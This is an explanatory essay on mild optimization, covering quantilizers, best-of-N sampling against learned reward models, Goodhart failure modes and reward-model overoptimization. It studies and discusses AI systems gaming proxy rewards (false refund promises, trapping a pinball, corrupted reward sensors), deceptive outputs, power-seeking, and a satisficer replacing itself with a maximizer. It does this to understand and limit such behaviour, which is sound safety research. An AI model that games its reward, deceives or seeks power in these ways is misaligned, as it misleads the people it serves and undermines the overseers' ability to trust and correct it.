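# Limited search as mild optimization, and how its safety weakens as compute grows

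## What search does to a policy's outputs, and why weak search might be safe

In many AI systems, a trained model proposes several candidate outputs, a second program scores them, and the system keeps one. Engineers call this procedure search. Chess and Go programs work roughly this way, as do some robot controllers and many language models that solve mathematics problems. More search uses more computing power and usually finds candidates with higher scores.

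In AI safety research, mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing its score as high as possible. A short LessWrong entry (plex and TurnTrout, 2020) presents it as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once someone optimizes it. A system that searches only a little resembles a mild optimizer, even if no one designed it as one. Some researchers therefore expect weak search to be fairly safe in practice. Others answer that this safety lasts only while computing power is scarce.

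### Drafts, scores and budgets

Suppose an assistant answers email for an online shop. For each message, a language model writes four drafts, a scoring program rates them, and the assistant sends the highest-rated one.

The base policy is the distribution of replies the assistant would send if it always sent its first draft. The rating is a proxy score, an imperfect measure of whether a reply is honest and useful, which is what the shop cares about. The shop might have trained the scoring program on customers' thumbs-up clicks, for example. The search budget, N, is the number of candidates drawn or simulations run for one decision, here four. Best-of-N sampling draws N independent outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

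Developers use search because it improves results. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work on tasks with checkable answers in which the share of problems solved by at least one sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. But a correct sample helps only if the scoring program selects it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses the same ingredients in a more general form: a function f for what people value, a function g for what the agent maximizes, a starting distribution p over states of the world, and a number k for the agent's optimizing power. p must give every state a nonzero probability. This matters for safety because any such state will eventually turn up if the search draws enough candidates.

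### How far a search moves the outputs

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel. The model writes a plain reply 60% of the time and an apologetic one 39% of the time. The remaining 1% of drafts promise a refund that the shop does not give. Customers like refunds, so the scoring program ranks the false promise first, the apology second and the plain reply last. Simple arithmetic gives the share of each reply among the emails that go out:

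| Reply | One draft | Four drafts | A hundred drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 13% | about 0% |
| Apologetic | 39% | 83% | 37% |
| False refund | 1% | 4% | 63% |

The density ratio of an output is its probability after search divided by its probability under the base policy. For the false refund, this ratio is about 4 with four drafts and about 63 with a hundred. The largest density ratio over all outputs limits how much search can multiply the probability of a harm, so it is the measure to use when the harm is rare and serious.

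KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence summarizes the whole shift as the average natural logarithm of the outputs' density ratios, with each output weighted by how often the search sends it. It is measured in nats, and with four drafts it is 0.48. The order of the two distributions matters, because the same shift measured from the base policy to the search is 0.61 nats. Work on language models generally uses the order that gives 0.48 here.

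KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a harmful reply becomes much more likely. Here the false refund, the only reply that could do damage, becomes four times as likely but contributes only about 0.05 of the 0.48 nats. The rest comes from the harmless shift from plain replies to apologetic ones.

### Why selecting on a score goes wrong

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant split this effect into four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of their own environment, uses the same four.

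Regressional Goodhart is the most benign kind. A rating is quality plus some error, so the top-rated draft also tends to have an error that raised its rating. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant puts the best player at 6'3", and a random seven-footer is probably worse. The winning draft will disappoint anyone who took its rating at face value, but it is still the best bet of the four, so sending it is the right decision. A Bayesian estimate, which discounts high scores for the noise in them, removes the disappointment, though Demski and Garrabrant warn that it is often intractable to compute and only as good as its prior assumptions.

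Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that it doesn't occur if one only samples cases with a high proxy value and never intervenes to produce them. An assistant that picks among drafts therefore avoids the problem, but a model retrained to score higher may not.

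Erik Jenner illustrated this difference in a thread under a post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, retrains a model to raise the scores that people give it. Jenner's example uses two positively correlated bell-curve quantities, X and Y. If you draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, its Y will very likely be unusually high too. If you instead shift the average of X upward until a typical draw matches the old top 0.1%, and change nothing else, Y does not rise. Buck doubted that retraining is worse in general, because retraining with a penalty on KL divergence leads, in theory, to a reweighted copy of the base policy.

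In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches a region where the old correlation no longer holds. Height predicts basketball ability, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example that is close to best-of-N sampling. The proxy and the true goal are two correlated quantities, and only points inside a large ball are feasible. We sample some points and keep the one with the highest proxy value. At first, larger samples improve both quantities. With enough points, the winner lies near the point of the ball where the proxy is highest, and the true value there is only average. This is called overoptimization, when a higher proxy score comes with lower true quality.

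It is unclear whether real replies have such a boundary. In the comments on Buck's post, davidad expected that some of the answers people approve of most are also maximally useful, in which case extremal Goodhart would rarely arise. Jenner was less sure, suggesting that the answers that are easiest to follow might tend to be false, and that raters might prefer them because they feel more confident judging them. Neither offered data, and whether the boundary exists probably depends on the task.

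Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent that games the measure, such as an aspiring professional basketball player who lies about his height. It may matter even for a mail assistant because, as Demski and Garrabrant argue, a sufficiently rich space of candidates is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the concern that someone who samples a language model often enough for the work of a brilliant biologist may get the output of a deceptive AI imitating one.

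Demski and Garrabrant claim that the four forms tend to start appearing in order as optimization power increases: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They qualify this with "roughly speaking" and report no measurements. Causal Goodhart also doesn't occur in a system that only samples. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" hardly resembles what the original law was about.

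The ordering is only a rule of thumb, but it gives weak search some theoretical support, because a search with a small budget would mostly run into the one form of failure in which picking the top score is still correct. It also implies that good results with a small budget are poor evidence of what will happen with a large one. Demski and Garrabrant stress that extremal failures may give little or no warning before they start.

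### Mild optimization, low impact and satisficing

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes mildness from two other ideas for restraining an AI system that are easily confused with it. Its example is a powerful AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to improve its score in the twentieth decimal place.

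Low impact concerns side effects. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) seek a powerful AI that will not change the world extensively, even if its goal is simple or dangerous. But a system that pushes its measured impact as close to zero as it can is likely to exploit any subtle flaw in the measure. Arbital therefore recommends combining low impact with mild optimization.

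Satisficing means accepting any option above a threshold, but this does little to guarantee mild behavior. If the painting AI gets a utility of 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, it still goes to extremes, because in an uncertain world a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance. A better version accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This allows mild plans, but it also allows extreme ones that meet the threshold, such as the satisficer replacing itself with a maximizer.

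The mail assistant fits this scheme awkwardly. It has no threshold or measure of side effects, and it ends with plain maximization by always sending the top-rated draft. Any mildness it has comes from the short list of drafts. A quantilizer is a proposed agent that instead picks at random from the top fraction q of a base policy's outputs, ranked by proxy score. A short list also doesn't prevent a draft from starting a stronger optimizer, a loophole that Arbital describes as the key unsolved part of mild optimization.

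### The argument and its premises

The general idea is old. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* says that as long as an AI does not devote too much optimization power to the proxy, the proxy and the true goal stay connected, so a moderate gain in one brings a moderate gain in the other. Applying this argument to search requires three premises.

1. The base policy is rarely harmful.
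2. A small search budget cannot move the outputs far from the base policy.
3. The budget stays small.

The safety of weak search depends mostly on the base policy behaving well. In the thread under Buck's post, davidad argued that a language model learns from internet text some of the real links between looking well reasoned and being coherent, and that filtering finished outputs preserves those links. However, nobody can write down a trusted distribution by hand, so developers train a model on human writing and hope the result can be trusted. A prompt that asks for a good person's plan may return the plan of someone who only believes himself to be good. One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* thought an unsafe training distribution was a more important weakness than the safety lost through filtering. Experiments with a filtered language model and a robot arm are relevant to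 this premise because they show what happens to failures that the base policy already produces occasionally.

LawrenceC, another commenter under Buck's post, illustrated the second premise with a numerical example. A million normal sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence scores 100,000. A random pick from the sentences scoring above 99 lands on the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries, roughly a hundred times its base rate. A maximizer picks it every time. How quickly a real search moves from behaving like the random pick to behaving like the maximizer is an empirical question. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) solves a simple model in which, if the judge is sufficiently misaligned, error falls with the number of samples up to an optimum and then rises. According to *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), earlier studies showed that more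 search can help but did not settle when it stops helping. The most direct tests of the premise are best-of-N sampling against a learned reward model, the tree search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, and beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the best few. Sampling methods that limit the shift by design are intended to keep the premise true even at large budgets.

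The search budget has stayed small so far because large searches take too much compute. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning regularly produces sentences more than 30 nats away from what the base model would write, whereas nobody will ever run best-of-N with the roughly 10 trillion samples that 30 nats would require. LawrenceC added that such a search would not clearly be safe either. Jenner suspected that filtering has a good reputation because people "basically never filter strongly enough" to match a retrained model. Reasoning models and coding agents test the third premise, since they can use far more computation on one task and can hand work to further searches. Retraining on the results of a search goes further and changes the base policy itself.

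### Safety as an accident of limited resources

Opponents of the argument can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a program would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If the result would be bad, the program has a bug, however unlikely the scenario. He compares it to a rocket whose engines would explode during a certain alignment of four planets. NASA engineers would not ignore that flaw just because the next such alignment is a century away. By this standard, the shop's scoring program is already broken because it ranks a false promise above an honest reply. A budget of four drafts only prevents most customers from receiving the false promise.

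*Robustness to Scale* makes a similar argument with less certainty. It argues that a design should not depend on the system being too weak to find the bad option, in part because capabilities may grow a lot in a short time. But this kind of robustness is very difficult to achieve, and the post concedes that people may have to rely on systems without it and "be careful not to push them too far".

A sceptic in the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* questioned whether a design must stay safe however much more capable one subsystem becomes than another. The sceptic saw little need for this if engineers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is small enough. The reply was that the system should then detect when the gap grows too wide and shut itself down. For the mail assistant, the equivalent would be a known safe value of N and a program that enforces it as a maximum.

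Businesses have a commercial incentive to exceed any such limit. Demski and Garrabrant complain that raising a quantilizer's risk setting seems to improve performance while also increasing the risk of failure, which may come suddenly. Raising N creates the same problem. A shop whose customers are happier with eight drafts than with four has good reason to try sixteen, and in the parcel example the customers' ratings would keep rising as false refunds became more common.

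## Quantilizers: the proposal that weak search is said to resemble

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximize. She was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is among the 2016 papers from AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. The abstract gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market. A maximizer would ignore whether it causes a market crash, because avoiding one isn't part of its goal.

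Taylor's remedy is to have the agent choose among actions people might plausibly take. The base policy could weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. Selecting by proxy score then favours useful actions, while the base policy keeps bizarre ones rare. For example, an AI system could lower cancer rates by making people die of some other disease first. People trying to cure cancer hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either, even if the action has a high proxy score.

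### The rule and its bound

A quantilizer ranks all actions by proxy score. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the actions' probabilities under the base policy, until the total reaches q. Then it draws one action at random from this top group, with the same relative probabilities as in the base policy. If p(a) is the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then:

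- Q(a) = p(a)/q for an action that fits entirely inside the top group
- Q(a) = whatever is left to bring the total to 1, for the action on the boundary
- Q(a) = 0 for every action below the boundary

With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base policy. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer that can only use actions the base policy sometimes takes.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Actions ranked above the boundary action, b, become exactly 1/q times as likely, and actions ranked below it get probability 0, so only b needs an argument. Let T be the total base probability of the actions ranked above b. Those actions receive a total probability of T/q, which leaves 1 − T/q for b. The top group's base probability reaches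 q only once the group includes b, so T plus b's base probability, p(b), is at least q. Dividing by q and rearranging shows that 1 − T/q is at most p(b)/q.

To derive the limit on harm, let c(a) be the harm that action a does, and assume it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Since Q(a) is at most p(a)/q, this sum is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If c(a) could be negative because some actions had hidden benefits, the proof would fail, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

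We can apply this to the mail assistant, whose scoring program ranks false refunds first, apologies second and plain replies last. Suppose each false refund costs the shop $50.

| | Base policy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Apologetic | 39% | 90% | 0% |
| False refund | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Expected cost per email | $0.50 | $5 | $50 |

The harm rises by the full factor of 10 or 100 because the scoring program ranks the worst reply highest. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer sends a false refund every time, just as a maximizer would. The quantilizer protects much better when the harm is rarer, as with LawrenceC's single adversarial sentence among a million normal ones.

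### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

Taylor's optimality theorem shows that the quantilizer earns the highest proxy score of any rule that keeps harm within a fixed multiple of the base policy's harm.

Suppose the designers know that the base policy's expected harm is k, but not which actions cause it. To find the worst case for a given rule, imagine an adversary who can assign the harm to any actions, as long as the average under the base policy stays at k. The adversary does best by putting all the harm on the action with the largest density ratio. If the base policy takes that action with probability p(a), its harm can be as large as k/p(a). The rule takes the action with probability Q(a), so the rule's worst-case expected harm is k × Q(a)/p(a), which is k times the largest density ratio. If the rule ever takes an action that the base policy never takes, the adversary can make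 that action as harmful as it likes without changing the average, so the worst-case harm has no upper limit.

To keep the worst-case harm at or below k/q, every density ratio must therefore be at or below 1/q. A quantilizer earns the highest expected score possible under that restriction by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, because staying close to a safe policy is already common in RLHF.

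The theorem also shows why penalizing unusual actions is not equivalent to quantilizing. Carey considers agents that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human demonstrations. If the possible actions form a continuum, like the angle of a robot's joint, any single action has a base probability of zero, so putting all the probability on one action makes the possible loss unlimited. A quantilizer avoids this by randomizing, but gets a lower proxy score.

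The guarantee can help with the choice of q as well. Suppose proxy scores under the base policy are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the true value of an action is its score minus a hidden harm that averages 0.1. Simple arithmetic gives the true value that a quantilizer can guarantee:

| q | Average proxy score | Worst-case hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
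| 0.1 | 95 | 1 | 94 |
| 0.045 | 97.8 | 2.2 | 95.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10 | 89.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 100 | about 0 |

The proxy score cannot exceed 100, but the possible harm keeps growing as q shrinks, so the guarantee is best at an intermediate value, about q = 0.045. If the hidden harm averaged 1 instead of 0.1, the best value of q would be about 0.14, and a 0.01-quantilizer could guarantee only −0.5. The designers therefore need a reasonable estimate of how much harm the base policy does to set q sensibly.

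### When hidden surprises can be good

These results assume that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse. Carey drops this assumption. He splits true performance into an explicit reward, which is the proxy score, and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. He requires the implicit reward to average at least −k across human demonstrations. He reasons that a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but shouldn't keep making it while demonstrating the task.

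If the implicit reward has an upper limit but no lower limit, so that hidden surprises can be extremely bad but not extremely good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If surprises can be extremely good but their harm is limited, the best choice is either maximizing the proxy or imitating the demonstrations, depending on how large a loss each could cause. If surprises can be extreme in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

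A quantilizer can do harm on average even when the people it imitates do not, although it uses the same actions. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. People who act this way do no harm on average. But because its proxy score does not register either effect, a 0.5-quantilizer might select exactly the harmful half and lose the benefits that balanced the harms. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

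It is hard to know how often this happens. An action's distant consequences may be enormously good or bad, and if so, imitation is the only safe choice for an agent with broad freedom. Narrow tasks are more promising. A false refund can cost the mail-order shop a lot of money, but few emails could bring it a large unexpected gain, so assuming an upper limit on such gains seems reasonable.

Carey also tested quantilization in three simulated games where the proxy rewards the wrong thing. In a version of Mountain Car, the goal is to drive out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward and stay up, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score subtracts a penalty for doing this. The quantilizers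 were neural networks trained to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three games and had low true scores, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

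Quantilization did best in Hopper, where it has no theoretical guarantee, rather than in Video Pinball, where it has one. Carey points out that the networks learned from only a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal quantilizer. A network trained on the top demonstrations may also do things that no demonstrator did, and the bound does not cover those. The experiments support the claim that limited optimization can beat full optimization of a bad proxy, but they provide little evidence about the 1/q bound.

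### When high scores and harm go together

A quantilizer can fail because of how harm varies with score. If almost every high-scoring action is harmful, no choice of q gives both a high score and safety. In other cases, good actions exist but occupy a thin band below the harmful ones, so a quantilizer selects only harmful actions if q is too small and mostly mediocre ones if q is too large. The designers may not know where the band lies, since they cannot measure the harm directly.

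The best reply is that the bound still holds in all these cases. If a fraction h of the base policy's outputs is harmful, at most h/q of the quantilizer's outputs are harmful, even if the harmful ones all receive the highest scores. With h = 1% and q = 0.1, at least 90% of the quantilizer's outputs are harmless. For a 0.1-quantilizer to produce only harmful outputs, at least 10% of the base policy's outputs must already be harmful, and few people would call such a base policy safe. However, the bound doesn't make the quantilizer useful if the proxy is so bad that no harmless outputs score highly.

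*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how much randomizing can help when harmful options are few. In the environments it studies, some states display a false reward. For example, a cleaning robot might find a place where its sensor always reports a perfect score. Even if only two states are corrupt, an agent that maximizes the displayed reward may settle in one of them forever. With 100 risky states, that agent's average loss can reach 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible. An agent that tries to infer the true reward can do equally badly, because it may be unable to tell which states are corrupt. A quantilizing agent picks at random among the high-reward states, so it does well when only a small share of them are corrupt.

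Designers can also try to make sure that good, safe actions exist. Suppose an AI system must make one paperclip, and its utility cannot exceed 1. If its designers leave steel, simple tools and a robot arm within reach, many ordinary plans will achieve nearly the maximum utility. A quantilizer with a moderate q would then probably choose one of them. This works because people can see that the task has a safe solution, which is much harder to know for a task that nobody has accomplished.

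### More power means more risk

A more general objection is that reducing q makes a quantilizer more capable but also loosens the limit on harm. If people almost never produce a brilliant solution, the quantilizer needs a very small q to find one, and it can then make a rare disaster up to 1/q times as likely.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 from the base policy solves a problem, and one in a billion causes a catastrophe. If the proxy ranks working plans at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will almost always return one, and the probability of catastrophe is at most one in a million. But if only one plan in a billion works, q must be one in a billion too, and the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe rises to 1. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how common working plans are relative to catastrophic ones under the base policy.

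Defenders of quantilizers can answer that the bound is a worst case. A harmful plan becomes more likely only if it also scores well, and many harmful plans would not. They can also say that quantilizers should be compared with maximizers, which have no such bound, and that quantilizers are meant for tasks that require little filtering. MIRI also mentions "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain, so the agent could still have large effects elsewhere. This would help if designers knew in advance which domain was dangerous. None of these replies helps much with tasks far beyond anything people normally do, where a powerful AI system would be most valuable.

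### Does a trustworthy base policy exist?

If the base policy is a model of human behavior, the 1/q bound multiplies the model's probability of a disastrous action, which may be higher than the human probability. Suppose people take some disastrous action once in 10 million cases, but the model, through an error in training, takes it once in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could then take it as often as once in 100 cases, instead of the once in 100,000 that an accurate model would allow.

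Establishing that the base policy is safe enough would also take a lot of testing. If we want a 0.01-quantilizer to cause a certain harm at most once in 10,000 decisions, the base policy must cause it at most once in a million. To be 95% confident of this from random testing alone, we would need to check about 3 million outputs and find no harm. The testers must also be able to recognize the harm, which may be difficult if it is, say, a subtle flaw in a long computer program.

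The base policy doesn't have to be perfect. Demski and Garrabrant find quantilization appealing because it lets us specify a class of actions that is safe on average, without trusting any individual action in it. This is a much weaker requirement than a maximizer's, which needs a proxy score with no errors among the top-scoring actions. Companies can estimate the average for everyday tasks like answering email by collecting millions of examples, but they have little data on rare disasters or unfamiliar tasks.

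A comment on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a quantilizer with a moderate q is easy to approximate well. For q = 0.1, engineers can draw a large sample from a language model, find the score that marks off the top tenth, and then draw new outputs until one exceeds it, which takes about ten draws on average. At q = one in a million, each decision takes about a million draws, so the practical difficulty is mainly with small q.

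### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Another argument against quantilizers is that one with q = 2^−n earns about as much proxy score as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. For n = 20, q is about one in a million. If this is right, quantilizing might be no safer than putting a superintelligent maximizer in a box and letting it send only short messages, an approach that many safety researchers already distrust.

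The first half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strategies that fit into n bits, so if the base policy favors short strategies, the best of these has a probability of at least roughly 2^−n, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer whose q is no larger than this probability selects only strategies that score at least as well as that one.

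A long numbered list of strategies sampled from the base policy can be used to show that the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A short program can generate this list using pseudorandom numbers. About one in every 2^n strategies on the list is in the top 2^−n by score, so the first of these should appear within a few times 2^n entries. Writing down its number takes only a little more than n bits. The optimizer can output that number with a short instruction to carry out the corresponding strategy.

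The best reply is that both halves of the argument are about proxy scores rather than harm. Suppose a 20-bit command would start a dangerous program that scores higher than anything else, and people would enter it only once in a trillion cases. The perfect optimizer enters it every time, while a quantilizer with a human base policy and q = 2^−20 enters it at most about once in a million cases. The first half of the argument fails here because a human base policy does not give every short command a reasonable probability.

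The argument is stronger if the base policy is something like a random computer program, since any short dangerous program then has a substantial base probability. A small q also involves a lot of selection. Choosing the top millionth of a distribution gives an agent as much room to improve its score as about 20 freely chosen bits, but this equivalence does not show that the two are equally dangerous.

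### Power-seeking

A different worry is that quantilizers might seek power for the same reasons that maximizers do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this tendency does not depend on perfect optimization. In its simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, while going right lets him end up with either a cherry or an apple. If an agent's goal ranks death highest, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two goals for which staying alive is best. Most ways of assigning the three values therefore favor survival, because survival leads to more outcomes.

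Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its goal in this way can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. They prove that retargetable procedures choose the larger set for most settings of the goal. In real life, staying active and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes available, so agents with many different goals might do both. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the same kind of analysis to quantilizers.

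However, the thesis uses a base policy that gives every outcome the same probability. In the Pac-Man example, this policy already survives two times out of three before any selection. Suppose instead that a quantilizer has a cautious base policy, which chooses death 98% of the time and each fruit 1% of the time. With q = 0.5, no outcome can become more than twice as likely, so the agent chooses death at least 96% of the time whatever its goal is. This agent is therefore not retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not apply to such agents.

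This protection also disappears as q falls. With q = 0.01, the same quantilizer always chooses the outcome its goal ranks highest, as a maximizer would. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people value systems they can direct towards many different results. A quantilizer is protected from power-seeking only while its base policy rarely seeks power and q is large enough to preserve that tendency.

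### What a real search would need

The proof of the harm bound needs only a limit on every density ratio, meaning how much more likely the search is to produce a given output than the base policy is. Any search with such a limit has expected harm of at most the limit multiplied by the base policy's expected harm, even if it doesn't draw at random from a top fraction as a quantilizer does. The limit has to cover every possible output, because a single exception could be the one that does the damage. It applies to one decision at a time and can multiply over a series of decisions, though *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step problems under an assumption that generalizes independent costs.

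The base policy must also be safe enough on average that the risk stays tolerable after the search multiplies it. If 1% of the mail assistant's first drafts promise a false refund and the shop can tolerate 5%, the search must not make any reply more than five times as likely. If 6% of the first drafts do so, the risk is too high even if the search changes nothing. A search that rewrites its drafts to raise their scores, instead of choosing among them, may have no limit on how much more likely it makes a reply, because it can produce replies that the base policy would almost never write.

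## Best-of-N sampling against a learned reward model

Best-of-N sampling can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base policy, which is the kind of limit the harm bound requires. In language models, the proxy score often comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Every reward model makes mistakes, and a larger N gives the search more chances to find them.

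### How selection changes each output's probability

Suppose an output y has probability p(y) under the base policy. Let F(y) be its score quantile, the probability that a fresh draft scores no higher than y. Best-of-N returns y if one of the N drafts is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N drafts could be the winner, so if we ignore ties:

probability of returning y = p(y) × N × F(y)^(N−1)

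Dividing by p(y) gives a density ratio of N × F(y)^(N−1). The highest-scoring output has F = 1, so its ratio is N. With four drafts, an output in the middle of the ranking has a ratio of 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so the search returns it half as often as the base policy would. The formula slightly overstates the probability of outputs that the base policy often repeats. For the mail assistant's false refund with four drafts, it gives 4%, while the exact figure is 3.94%.

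Best-of-N sampling makes any output at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy, however the drafts are scored. An output y can win only if it appears among the N drafts, and the probability of that is at most N × p(y), where p(y) is its probability under the base policy. This cap holds when there are ties, and even if an adversary picks the winner. Expected harm is therefore at most N times the base policy's.

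For the KL divergence, we average the logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs that the search returns. The score quantile u of a returned output has density N × u^(N−1), and the average of ln u under this density is −1/N. The divergence is therefore ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N), or:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With four drafts, this comes to 0.64 nats. The mail assistant's distribution of replies shifted by only 0.48 nats because it has three kinds of reply, and choosing between two equally rated apologies does not shift the distribution.

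### Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 have the same worst-case limit, but they are not the same procedure:

| | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Mean score quantile | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Share of outputs from the base policy's top 1% | 63% | 100% |

Best-of-100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of drawing nothing from the top 1%, in which case it returns an output from below that range. This makes it milder than the quantilizer on average, but it doesn't lower the limit for the very highest-scoring outputs.

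A developer who wants to limit KL divergence would choose best-of-N, while one who worries about rare disasters would choose the quantilizer. To match the quantilizer's mean quantile of 0.995, best-of-N needs 199 drafts, and its density ratio can then reach 199. The quantilizer therefore achieves a higher score for the same worst-case risk, which follows from Taylor's optimality theorem. If both procedures are instead allowed a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, best-of-N can use about 270 drafts and reaches a mean quantile of 0.996, slightly above the quantilizer's.

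### How the protection erodes

Suppose one draft in a million is harmful and the proxy ranks it first. Best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the drafts, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N:

| N | KL divergence | Probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 0.63 |

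If the shop answers 10,000 emails a day, a single draft per email produces one harmful reply about every 100 days. Best-of-100 produces about one a day, and best-of-10,000 about 100 a day. The computing cost grows in proportion to N, and so does the probability of the harmful output until it becomes common. If the price of a draft halves and the shop spends the savings on more drafts, the rate of harm doubles. This growth is hard to see in the KL divergence, which rises by only about 4.6 nats for every hundredfold increase in N.

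The worst case is a harmful output that gets the highest score. A harmful output that scores well but not best becomes more common as N grows, then almost disappears. If it sits at the 99th percentile, its density ratio (how many times as likely the search is to return it as the base policy) peaks at about 37 when N is around 100. At N = 1,000 the ratio is only 0.04, because better-scoring drafts almost always beat it. Searching more can therefore make a system safer if the proxy correctly ranks enough good outputs above the bad ones. A safety filter that draws several candidates depends on the same condition.

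The cap gives little protection against common failures, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. For these failures, the result depends on how true quality varies with the proxy score, and researchers have to measure that relationship.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each pair of answers, it always labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then ran best-of-N with each small model as the proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the winning answers.

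As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the base policy's average gold score is set to zero, the following curve fits the gold score R:

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β), and its height there is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence.

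Past the peak, average quality falls slowly as the number of drafts, N, increases, because N grows exponentially with the KL divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats (about 150 drafts), the answers still keep three quarters of the best gain at 9 nats (about 22,000 drafts). The gain disappears only at 16 nats (about 24 million drafts). A developer who goes somewhat past the peak therefore loses little average quality, at least while the formula holds.

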